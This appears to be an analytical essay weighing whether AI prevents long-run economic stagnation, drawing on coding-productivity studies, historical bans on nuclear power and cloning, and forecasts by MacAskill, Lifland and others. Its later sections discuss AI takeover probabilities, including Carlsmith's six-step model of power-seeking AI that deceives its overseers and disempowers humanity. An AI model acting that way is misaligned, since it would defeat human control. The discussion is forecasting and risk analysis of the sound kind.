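Anthropic has also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from this that coding agents must have more than doubled Anthropic researchers' output, even though coding is only part of their job. He assumes that the code is as good, line for line, as it was before 2025 and no more verbose. Others at METR disagree, and the GitHub data give them some support, since developers wrote 17 times as many lines for 1.3 times as many releases.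 Human review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic too, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to correct for wordy code by estimating how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. It studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced changes estimated to take such an engineer more than 24 hours. However, AI models made the estimates, and a change that would take a long time to reproduce may still be of little use.

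Survey estimates of the gains from AI are hard to reconcile. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic report with a figure of roughly 4 times. They find the size of the gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear. The trend is safer to rely on, given how badly the developers in METR's original trial misjudged their own speed.

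### Can AI do a whole research project?

Writing code faster won't replace researchers if people still have to decide what to investigate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the whole research process. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and further money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers, after spending months on the same questions, then graded the agents' results as they would any other submission.

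The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed ideas similar to those of the human authors, then rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats to the text instead of redesigning the study. A repeat on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

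Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But bias among the human graders can't explain the whole result, because the AI reviewers had already found many of the same faults and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The result applies to mid-2026 models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer ones.

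AI-written papers have done better in ordinary peer review. Kirgis and colleagues mention AI Scientist-v2, a system that produced three papers for a conference workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A developer who submits many papers can also publicise only the successes.

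Agents do best where a computer can score each attempt. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, though the models still fail most complex debugging problems. Even optimisation gets harder once people have found the easy improvements. METR gave six AI models a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had already made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that each model could spend up to $10,000 but made only small further contributions. METR estimates that people in the contest needed about 16 hours of work for each one percent gain.

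### Can AI research keep accelerating itself?

If better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI, small gains today could become very large ones. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*.

As in the rest of the economy, each advance tends to make the next one harder, so the feedback has to grow faster than the difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. On those figures, researchers must double their effort each time efficiency doubles to keep up the same rate of progress.

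Doubling efficiency also makes AI more capable. It adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. The acceleration sustains itself if those 4.5 points at least double the productivity of AI research, or raise it by about 15 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent, based on the productivity gains that AI engineers report. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research productivity by roughly half while the research becomes twice as difficult, so progress would slow unless companies kept adding researchers or computers.

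This result depends heavily on uncertain estimates. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from a factor of 1.5 a year for small models to a factor of 10. If the true figure were 10 and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall from 15 percent to about 7 percent, and the estimated 9 percent would exceed it. But the 9 percent is based on self-reported gains and may be too high. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also think the feedback has been getting stronger.

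Computing power could become a bottleneck even if AI did all the thinking. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and by one estimate OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and the rest on final training runs. If AI made researchers ten times as quick at devising experiments, many of those experiments would have to wait for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to try to estimate how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

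Acceleration might also come in spurts. If training software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, and further progress has to come from elsewhere in the system. But companies can use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. That growth eases the bottleneck for as long as investors, factories and power stations can sustain it.

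### Beyond software

AI research could accelerate while the rest of the economy hardly changes. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from broad ones that raise economic output. Progress may be quickest in fields like programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. To prevent stagnation, AI would also have to speed up research in medicine, farming, energy and manufacturing, where checking an answer often means building something and waiting. The trials and company studies above provide no evidence about those fields.

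Businesses outside the AI industry report little change. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

An increase of that size wouldn't show that AI speeds up research. If call centres use AI to answer more calls with the same staff, total factor productivity rises while they adopt the tools and then levels off. Faster research would keep growth higher even after most firms had adopted AI. If AI doubled research effort across the American economy, the growth equation implies that total factor productivity would grow about 2 percent a year rather than 1, once the new discoveries had reached production. Annual figures vary so much that even a doubling of growth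 would take years to confirm.

Data from individual fields could provide a clearer answer. The stagnation argument is about a shortage of human researchers, so the most useful measure is a field's progress per researcher. A lasting rise in fields where this measure has fallen, such as corn breeding and drug discovery, would be strong evidence that AI can make up for the shortage, especially if the number of scientists didn't rise to match. Such a rise may take a while to appear in medicine, because a drug that AI helps design in 2026 still has to go through years of clinical trials.

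## Would AI that comes later prevent stagnation just as well?

If AI can make up for the shortage of researchers, then transformative AI would prevent stagnation, but getting it sooner might not make stagnation any less likely. If it arrives in 2042 instead of 2040, growth stays slow for two more years and then picks up. The delay makes stagnation more likely only if something could happen in those two years that keeps people from building transformative AI for many generations, or forever.

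### The yearly chance of a lasting stop

Suppose for illustration that such an event, called a lasting stop here, has a 0.2 percent chance of happening in each year before transformative AI exists. If AI would otherwise arrive in twenty years, the chance that a lasting stop comes first is 1 − 0.998^20, or 3.9 percent. Bringing AI forward by two years cuts this to 1 − 0.998^18, or 3.5 percent. The speed-up therefore lowers the chance of stagnation by about 0.4 percentage points if a world without AI is certain to stagnate, and by about 0.2 points if such a world has only an even chance of stagnating.

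| Yearly chance of a lasting stop | Chance of losing AI, arrival in 20 years | Chance of losing AI, arrival in 18 years | Gain from the speed-up, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.02 |
| 0.05% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.1 |
| 0.2% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 1.7 |

The gain from developing AI sooner is roughly the yearly chance of stagnation multiplied by the number of years saved, so the argument for speed depends on a yearly chance that nobody has measured.

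The table also assumes a permanent ban. A fifty-year ban would add fifty years of state risk, or a 4.9 percent chance of catastrophe at the earlier illustrative hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Avoiding it is therefore worth about a twentieth as much as avoiding a permanent ban.

The benefit of getting AI sooner also depends on whether the risk of stagnation builds up each year or arises at a particular stage of AI development. A pandemic could strike in any year, so getting AI sooner leaves fewer years in which one could come first. But people may be most likely to ban AI when it reaches some alarming stage, such as replacing most office workers. If the chance of a ban at that stage is 2 percent, reaching it in 2030 rather than 2032 doesn't lower that chance. Speed would then help only by getting AI past that stage before legislators could react.

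### Running short of researchers or money

A shrinking supply of researchers is the slowest of the threats. World population will probably keep growing for decades, and AI is a small field that can recruit from larger ones. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that its research effort has recently been tripling every year. Even if the number of AI researchers fell by 1 percent a year forever, starting now, they would still do as much work in total as today's researchers would do in a century. Population decline would prevent transformative AI only if developing it takes more work than that.

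The boom in computing power could end much sooner. The world's AI computing power has been doubling about every seven months, which would multiply it a thousandfold in six years. Investors and power companies can't keep that up for long. But chips would probably keep getting cheaper after spending levelled off. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, notes that the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, a constant budget would buy a thousand times as much computing after 20 to 30 years. Progress in chips might also slow if chipmakers lost their biggest customers, but an investment bust seems more likely to delay AI for a long time than to stop it permanently.

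The possibility of a long delay still supports the case for speed. If AI is almost within reach when the money runs out, being two years further ahead could save an extra twenty years. If the chance of this is 10 percent, the speed-up saves two more years on average, and at 0.2 percent a year its value doubles to about 0.8 percentage points. But companies that speed up by spending more may also end the boom sooner, which would cancel some of this gain.

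### Nuclear power

A lasting ban is the threat with the most historical precedent. Barnett estimates a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date will delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments could outlaw it, as many have outlawed human cloning. They could keep extending a temporary pause, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a complete phase-out. Or regulators could make the rules so strict that building AI becomes unprofitable, as he thinks happened to nuclear power in the United States.

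In 1973, the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20 percent since the late 1980s, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. The organisation's summary of its case studies, *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations*, explains that new technologies usually get cheaper as companies build more of them. Nuclear plants did too until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition cut the number of new plants. Engineers then learned more slowly how to build them cheaply, and the high costs discouraged further building.

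Several countries have recently begun to relax their restrictions on nuclear power. Italian voters effectively ended their country's nuclear programme in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and rejected nuclear power again in 2011. In September 2026 the Italian Senate gave final approval to a legal framework for new reactors (Associated Press, *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy*, 2026). Support was strongest among younger Italians, who don't remember Chernobyl. Swiss voters approved a ban on new plants in 2017. Their parliament voted to lift it in June 2026, but voters will have the final say (Dönmez, *Swiss parliament backs lifting ban on new nuclear power plants*, 2026). Taiwan shut down its last reactor in May 2025, but in November 2026 about 62 percent of voters chose to abandon the phase-out policy (Eurasia Review, *Taiwan Votes In Favor Of Return To Nuclear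 Energy*, 2026).

None of these votes authorises a reactor. Italy has already gone almost forty years without nuclear power, though that is still far short of the centuries that worry MacAskill.

The restraint on nuclear power never covered the whole world either. Nuclear plants generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), although their share of the world's electricity had fallen from around 17 percent in the mid-1990s to 9 percent. Construction began on eleven reactors that year, nine in China and two in Russia. If other countries banned AI and China did not, AI would probably come later and from a different country.

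But the delay could be long. AI Impacts argues that innovation depends on a few places with the right skills, money and institutions, and that when regulation crushes innovation in one of them, it often doesn't move elsewhere. Other countries find it much easier to copy a finished technology than to invent one. AI Impacts says the countries now building nuclear plants still use designs from before 1970.

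### Human cloning

Restraint on human cloning has spread much further. After Dolly the sheep was announced in 1997, governments rushed to outlaw the cloning of people, and by 2017 more than 40 countries had banned it, according to Masci (2017). The United States and China had no such law. Yet nobody has cloned a person, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning*. *The global governance of human cloning* recounts that the United Nations managed only a non-binding General Assembly declaration in 2005, not a binding treaty, and that a UNESCO working group was still calling for a ban ten years later. Greely (2020), in *‘A real mystery’*, points out that many countries have never banned cloning, so the law alone can't explain why nobody has announced an attempt.

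Human cloning shows that restraint can hold for nearly thirty years without a world government to enforce it. But few people have much to gain from a clone. Many scientists think the procedure can never be safe, the public overwhelmingly opposes it, and researchers found other ways to make the stem cells they had wanted from cloned embryos. A country that refused AI able to do most intellectual work would give up much more.

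Nuclear power is a harder test because replacing American coal plants with it could save tens of billions of dollars a year. But much of the benefit would be better public health, which a power company can't sell. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations* treats this as the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show anyone resisting a strong temptation.

### How long could a ban on AI last?

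Barnett thinks governments would tend to extend a pause, because nobody can prove that a new AI system is safe. He also doubts that they could delay AI by more than a few decades without a global police state. If an international ban made computer hardware eleven times as expensive, falling chip prices would cancel the increase in about a decade, and better algorithms would reduce the amount of computing needed. Any country that broke the ban could become extremely rich. He observes that governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though a country gains much less from being a tax haven than it would from breaking an AI ban.

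AI Impacts thinks ordinary regulation could hold AI back while the rest of the economy kept growing, as the American economy did without new nuclear plants. Algorithms would improve more slowly once money and talent had left the field, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and the equipment used to produce them. Officials also can't easily tell a promise of enormous wealth from the hype around other technologies. But AI Impacts concedes that most of its historical evidence concerns pauses of about fifty years. For a ban to last a thousand years, its supporters would have to win over each new generation, and a police state would face the same problem.

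Taboos can also collapse quickly. Scientists long avoided research on cooling the planet artificially, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold.

These cases make a ban of several decades plausible but provide almost no evidence for one lasting centuries. To turn Barnett's estimate into a yearly figure, suppose the restrictions he has in mind would come within the next 25 years and one in ten would become permanent. His 10 to 50 percent then implies a 1 to 5 percent chance of a permanent stop, or about 0.04 to 0.2 percent a year. Bringing AI forward by two years would lower the chance of losing it by about 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and no case here is old enough to check it.

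### Haste, accidents and bans

Accelerating AI could also lead to the ban it was meant to prevent. Italy turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl, and Germany declared a moratorium after Fukushima. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of embryos that became babies, although leading researchers considered the risks too great for clinical trials. Prominent scientists then called for a moratorium on heritable genome editing, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

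It is hard to tell how much accidents cause opposition and how much they give existing opponents a memorable example. AI Impacts' summary of its case studies leaves both possibilities open. It also notes that regulators take the blame for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, which makes them slow to relax rules after an accident.

Suppose companies bring AI forward by two years, partly by skipping tests, and this raises the chance of a serious accident by 5 percentage points. If one such accident in ten leads to a lasting ban, the haste adds 0.5 points to the chance of losing AI, more than the 0.4 points gained in the original example. If only one in a hundred does, it adds 0.05 points and most of the gain remains. This is a problem for anyone who favours speed because bans are easy to start and hard to end, since those same features make an accident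 more likely to lead to a lasting ban. The objection is weaker against ways of speeding up AI that don't cut corners, such as making chips cheaper.

### Catastrophe and social decline

A war or pandemic could also end AI research. If it killed everyone, it would itself be an existential catastrophe, and if survivors rebuilt, AI would probably arrive late. AI Impacts cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from biological threats over the next century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.03 percent a year, so getting AI two years sooner would lower the risk by about 0.07 percentage points if AI ended the danger on arrival. But AI Impacts says it is unclear whether more powerful AI would make biological threats easier or harder to handle.

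Social decline would take longer. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a passage AI Impacts quotes, sees a more than 50 percent chance that without AI people will be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a hundred years. At a constant annual rate, a 50 percent risk over a century is about 0.7 percent a year, so getting AI two years sooner would avoid about 1.4 percentage points of risk. But apart from engineered pandemics, he worries mostly about trends such as economic stagnation, rising authoritarianism and falling birth rates, which he expects to take a few generations to become critical. A modest speed-up would remove only early years, when decline had done little damage. AI Impacts replies that none of these problems comes close to a 50 percent chance of causing death or dystopia within a century.

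### Other remedies for stagnation

Some other ways to reduce stagnation would also hasten dangerous AI. A 2022 forum post, *Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?*, takes this concern to an extreme. It argues that freer immigration, cheaper housing in technology centres and cheap energy would all make AI arrive sooner, so people who think the risk from AI outweighs everything else should perhaps oppose them. Its author finds the conclusion distasteful and lists several objections. The effects might be tiny, the policies might take too long to matter, and more talented people in the same cities might speed up safety research too.

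The argument is strongest for energy. Taiwan's opposition party presented the nuclear referendum as a way to power the AI and semiconductor industries, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan votes to end nuclear-free policy, opening door to nuclear power use* (2026). The post also suggests that cheap electricity for large experiments would probably help AI's capabilities more than its safety. Immigration is less closely tied to AI, because a scientist who moves to a better laboratory may work on vaccines or batteries. Immigration lets more people use their talent for research, though it doesn't add to the world's population.

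Governments can fund research that involves almost no AI, such as crop breeding or clinical trials, but this only postpones stagnation. Doubling the world's research effort would replace about 18 years of growth in that effort at 4 percent a year, and a government can't keep doubling its budget.

Genetic enhancement would hardly affect AI in the next two decades, because a child conceived in 2030 would probably not start a research career until the 2050s. It could help in the twenty-second century, when stagnation looks more likely, but it faces legal as well as technical obstacles. Of 39 countries in one survey, 25 banned human germline editing by law and four by guidelines, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*. Lifland expects that a country facing stagnation would overcome such taboos. But that country would have at least as much reason to lift a ban on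 AI, because AI could add research effort without waiting for children to grow up. If Lifland is right, then, a lasting ban on AI is also unlikely.

Specialised scientific AI, which Keep The Future Human recommends, may be the best compromise. A program that predicts protein shapes can speed up drug research without being able to run a company or an army. It does compete with general AI for chips and engineers, and its profits could help pay for more of both. It also faces the bottleneck described earlier, because people would still have to do the remaining judgement and planning. Automating those steps would remove the bottleneck, but AI that can do them is closer to the kind people fear.

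Governments could also reduce the chance of a lasting stop directly. If a law restricting AI expired on a fixed date, legislators would have to vote to renew it, so a temporary measure would be less likely to become permanent. Cutting the yearly chance of a lasting stop from 0.2 to 0.15 percent would lower the chance of losing AI over twenty years by about one percentage point. That is more than twice the gain from bringing AI forward by two years, and it would leave safety researchers as much time as before.

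## Forecasts of stagnation and of AI catastrophe

The value of avoiding a ban on AI depends on how likely the world is to stagnate without it, and the danger of hurrying depends on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Nobody can calculate either probability from past frequencies, so people on both sides rely on judgement. MacAskill and Lifland both put numbers on their judgements in 2022. Some of those numbers now look wrong, but the reasoning behind them still helps explain the disagreement.

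### Four paths to 2100

In What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, MacAskill divides the possible futures up to 2100 into four.

| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| Growth of world GDP slows, tending towards stagnation | 35% |
| GDP grows faster than before, perhaps because of AI | 30% |
| GDP keeps growing at 2–4% a year | 25% |
| A global catastrophe kills billions of people | 10% |

He puts the chance of AI takeover at around 3 percent this century, and the chance of civilisation ending from other causes at between 0.1 and 1 percent. He warns readers not to rely on these figures. He calls the uncertainty extraordinary, thinks a reasonable person could hold very different views, and expected to disagree with several of his numbers by the time the book came out.

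The 35 percent may include futures much milder than the stagnation that worries MacAskill, because GDP also depends on population. If world population stops growing and output per person rises 1.5 percent a year, GDP growth is below the 2–4 percent range, but incomes still triple by 2100. So even on his view, the probability that technology almost stops improving before 2100 is probably lower than 35 percent. But the forecast ends in 2100, and the growth and population records suggest that stagnation without AI is a greater danger in the following century.

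Lifland puts the probability of stagnation at 5 percent in *My take on What We Owe the Future*. Five members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group that chooses its members mainly for their past accuracy, had the same combined forecast. Their individual forecasts ranged from 1 to 10 percent, so even the highest was less than a third of MacAskill's. However, Lifland was one of the five, and the group is small.

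### Why the two risks depend on each other

Lifland gives transformative AI an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2100 if no catastrophe comes first. If such AI would prevent stagnation, stagnation this century has at most a 20 percent chance. A high chance of transformative AI also makes AI takeover more likely, since AI can't take over unless someone builds it. A forecaster who becomes more confident that powerful AI is coming should therefore usually give stagnation a lower probability and AI takeover a higher one.

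The probability of stagnation is the chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive, multiplied by the chance of stagnation without it. Lifland gives 5 percent to stagnation and 20 percent to transformative AI not arriving, so his chance of stagnation without transformative AI is 5/20, or 25 percent. MacAskill never stated his probability of transformative AI, so Lifland inferred it by adding MacAskill's 30 percent for faster growth, assuming nearly all of it came from AI, to his 3 percent for takeover. That leaves a 67 percent chance of no transformative AI. Dividing MacAskill's 35 percent for stagnation by that 67 percent gives about a 52 percent chance of stagnation without transformative AI.

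Adding the 3 percent may count some worlds twice, because MacAskill's four paths already add up to 100 percent and an AI takeover could happen in a fast-growing economy. Leaving it out only lowers the 52 percent to 50. The assumption about faster growth matters more. If MacAskill also expected AI to arrive in some of the worlds where growth stays at 2–4 percent, the implied chance of stagnation without AI would be higher than 52 percent.

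Combining one man's view of AI with the other's view of a world without it shows which disagreement matters more.

| Chance of stagnation without transformative AI | If transformative AI has a 33% chance by 2100 | If it has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 52% (MacAskill, as inferred) | 35% | 10% |
| 25% (Lifland) | 17% | 5% |

Changing only the AI forecast lowers MacAskill's estimate of the chance of stagnation from 35 to 10 percent, while changing only his view of a world without AI lowers it to 17 percent. More than half of their disagreement about stagnation is therefore about AI. The rest comes from matters covered earlier, such as how fast research productivity is falling and whether countries would turn to cloning or genetic enhancement.

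For someone weighing a permanent ban on AI, the useful figures are the 52 and 25 percent. The 35 and 5 percent already allow for the chance that AI arrives and prevents stagnation, which a ban would rule out. Even the conditional figures fit a ban imperfectly. They cover every way in which AI might fail to arrive, including the possibility that it is too hard to build. A society that banned AI might also be hostile to other technology, which would make stagnation more likely, or it might already have good specialised AI, which would make stagnation less likely.

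The 20 percent ceiling also leaves out stagnation that begins after transformative AI arrives. Such AI could arrive in 2040, for example, and a government could then use it to suppress further change. MacAskill gives more than a 10 percent chance to *value lock-in* this century, meaning that some set of values becomes so dominant that it shapes civilisation indefinitely. Most locked-in values wouldn't require technology to stop advancing, but some might. In that case faster AI would bring on stagnation instead of preventing it.

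### From 3 percent to 35 percent

Lifland bases his estimate of AI takeover mainly on a framework by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The framework concerns AI systems that outperform people at tasks useful for gaining power, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to overpower humans. Carlsmith splits the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimates the probability of each, given that the earlier steps have happened.

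| Step | Lifland's probability |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2100 | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 85% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but look attractive | 75% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 90% |
| They permanently disempower all of humanity | 80% |
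| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 35 percent. Lifland defends the third step by comparing people who control a much more capable AI to a child who has to hire an adult to run a company and can't easily tell an honest candidate from a good liar. His main hope is that less dangerous AI can help solve the problem. On the fifth step, he hopes that an early disaster might frighten people into acting, or that killing everyone turns out to be very hard.

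Taking ten percentage points off each step reduces the total from 35 to 16 percent. Lifland says further thought could move his estimate anywhere from 10 to 90 percent. Carlsmith first put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, then raised it to more than 10 percent by May 2022. Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, two reviewers of Carlsmith's work whom Lifland found especially persuasive, gave more than 77 percent and 65 percent, respectively. Samotsvety's combined forecast for an AI takeover by 2100 was 25 percent.

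Unlike their disagreement about stagnation, Lifland and MacAskill's disagreement about takeover comes mostly from how dangerous each thinks transformative AI would be. On Lifland's reading, MacAskill puts the probability of transformative AI at 33 percent and of AI takeover at 3 percent, which implies that transformative AI leads to takeover about 9 percent of the time. Lifland's own figures imply 44 percent. If MacAskill accepted Lifland's 80 percent for transformative AI but kept the 9 percent, his probability of takeover would rise only to about 7 percent.

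The 80 percent figure rests partly on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing it would take to create transformative AI. One version assumes that developers would have to match all the computation performed by animals over the whole of evolution, and it still gives a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100. Lifland treats this as a rough lower bound. He adds that existing training methods already seemed a somewhat plausible route to transformative AI, that developers would have nearly eighty years to improve them, and that AI had begun to speed up AI research. In 2022 he gave only a 10 to 15 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years, so his argument about stagnation did not depend on AI arriving soon.

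### How long would stagnation last?

MacAskill suggests that the expected length of stagnation is over 1,000 years. Lifland estimates 600 years, and is 70 percent confident that the right figure is below 1,000. They disagree mostly about the chance of very long stagnation. In MacAskill's example, a 10 percent chance of stagnation lasting 10,000 years adds 1,000 years to the expected length. Lifland puts the chance of stagnation lasting at least 10,000 years below 2 percent, which would add less than 200 years if no stagnation lasted much longer than that.

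MacAskill thinks a shared global culture could prolong stagnation, especially under a world government that opposed science. Lifland replies that the world is still quite diverse, and sees less than a 5 percent chance that it will become uniform and stay that way for thousands of years. Enforcing uniformity for that long would probably require advanced technology, which a stagnant world would have less of.

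On population decline, MacAskill notes that modern secular culture has already drawn in some religious groups that used to have large families. Lifland expects the remaining high-fertility groups to reverse the decline unless the world has become very uniform, so he treats the population argument as largely the same as the one about culture. His point about double counting is fair, but cultures can differ in language and religion and still all have few children.

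Lifland finds repeated catastrophes the most plausible cause of a very long stagnation, perhaps because they don't depend on a uniform culture. A disaster every few centuries would keep the world poor for longer, and each one might kill everyone, so the length of such a stagnation is hard to separate from its danger.

Lifland expects a shorter stagnation than MacAskill does and thinks one is about a seventh as likely, so he concludes that MacAskill overrates the resulting extinction risk about tenfold. This calculation treats risk as proportional to the stagnation's expected length, which is reasonable only if the hazard is low. To see why, suppose Lifland's stagnation has a 2 percent chance of lasting ten thousand years and otherwise lasts about 408 years, for an average of 600.

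| Yearly chance of extinction | Extinction risk, MacAskill's example | Extinction risk, Lifland's 600-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 35% |

At the higher hazard, Lifland's stagnations are more dangerous than MacAskill's, even though their average length is shorter. Most of MacAskill's end after two centuries, while most of Lifland's last twice as long, and the extra millennia in MacAskill's extreme cases add little risk. Lifland didn't specify the distribution of lengths used here, and MacAskill offered his as an illustration, but the sevenfold difference in probability matters far more than the difference in length.

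### MacAskill's view since 2022

MacAskill now expects powerful AI much sooner. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He put the existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 percent, which he called optimistic compared with people who worry most about AI. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) wrote that a more than 80 percent chance of surviving this century and avoiding a permanent loss of control was close to his view.

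MacAskill doesn't appear to have published a new probability of stagnation. His page at Forethought, the research institute where he works, lists several 2026 articles about AI, but none from that year with "stagnation" in the title. He did say in the interview that, without AI, he would expect technological progress over the next century to be less impressive than it was from 1925 to 2025. So he seems to have remained pessimistic about a world without AI while becoming more confident that AI will arrive.

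If he kept the inferred 52 percent and now gave transformative AI an 80 percent chance by 2100, his probability of stagnation this century would be about 10 percent. If he gave AI a 90 percent chance, it would be about 5 percent. These are guesses at what he might say today, but any large rise in his forecast for AI must lower his probability of stagnation unless he has also become more pessimistic about a world without it.

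MacAskill's reasons for considering acceleration have changed too. In a later forum exchange, he wrote that he was fairly agnostic about speeding up AI development at present but leaned towards thinking it "mildly good", because an earlier start could make the most rapid phase of progress more gradual and give society an earlier warning. He didn't mention stagnation. He also wants to slow the later period in which AI rapidly improves AI, and thinks how that period unfolds matters much more than when it happens.

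### Newer forecasts

In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety surveyed the people due to attend, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopted it. The median respondent gave this a 50 percent chance by 2033. The survey also asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25 percent, the mean was 34 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

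People who think AI is harmless or far away seldom make a career of preventing AI disasters, so this sample leans towards early dates and high risks. Dates were far more spread out in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Each researcher gave a date by which full automation was as likely as not, and the middle half of these dates ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120, compared with 2031 to 2036 in the 2026 survey. Two and a half years of progress explain some of the difference, and the questions weren't identical, but the choice of respondents probably explains much of it.

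Broader forecasts of catastrophe tend to be lower. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) cites estimates of the risk of human extinction of about 4 percent from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1 percent from a survey of superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions). It also cites Toby Ord's estimate of 16 percent for total existential risk this century. These estimates differ partly because they are worded differently.

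| Forecaster | Event, this century | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 2022 | AI takeover | about 3% |
| Lifland, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI takeover | 35% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | AI takeover, if no catastrophe comes first | 25% |
| MacAskill, 2025 | Existential catastrophe from AI (no date given) | 1–10% |
| 59 specialists, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 25% (median) |
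| Metaculus | Extinction, any cause | about 4% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction, any cause | 1% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe, any cause | 16% |

An outcome in which AI took control but left people alive would count in the specialists' survey but not in the Metaculus or superforecaster figures. The survey's respondents also read the question differently. One wouldn't count disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that it might not be bad.

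Forecasts of when AI will arrive have changed quickly. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland and Kokotajlo now work together, predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Between late 2025 and early 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. They based the revision partly on METR's updated measurements and results from newer models. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls making a video about why experts had moved their forecasts later over the previous year. By the time he published it, many had begun to move them earlier again.

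Such revisions hardly affect the probability of stagnation this century, because AI that arrives in 2036 instead of 2033 still arrives long before 2100. What matters more is the chance that it doesn't arrive this century at all, and a median date is little help in estimating that. In January 2026, Lifland, a forecaster known for early dates, gave a 10 percent chance that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would come after 2165 or never. This isn't his exact chance of a century without transformative AI, which could come earlier than superintelligence, but it does leave some room for stagnation.

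### How far to trust the numbers

Forecasters earn good records on questions that resolve within months or a few years, such as elections and wars. Nobody has a record on events eighty years away, and if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Lifland recognises this problem, and explains that when he says he is 95 percent confident that MacAskill's 35 percent is too high, he means that an ideal process of reasoning from present evidence would probably reach a lower number. He imagines a hundred or so very reasonable people and many experts having a thousand years to agree on one, which makes his claim clear but impossible to test.

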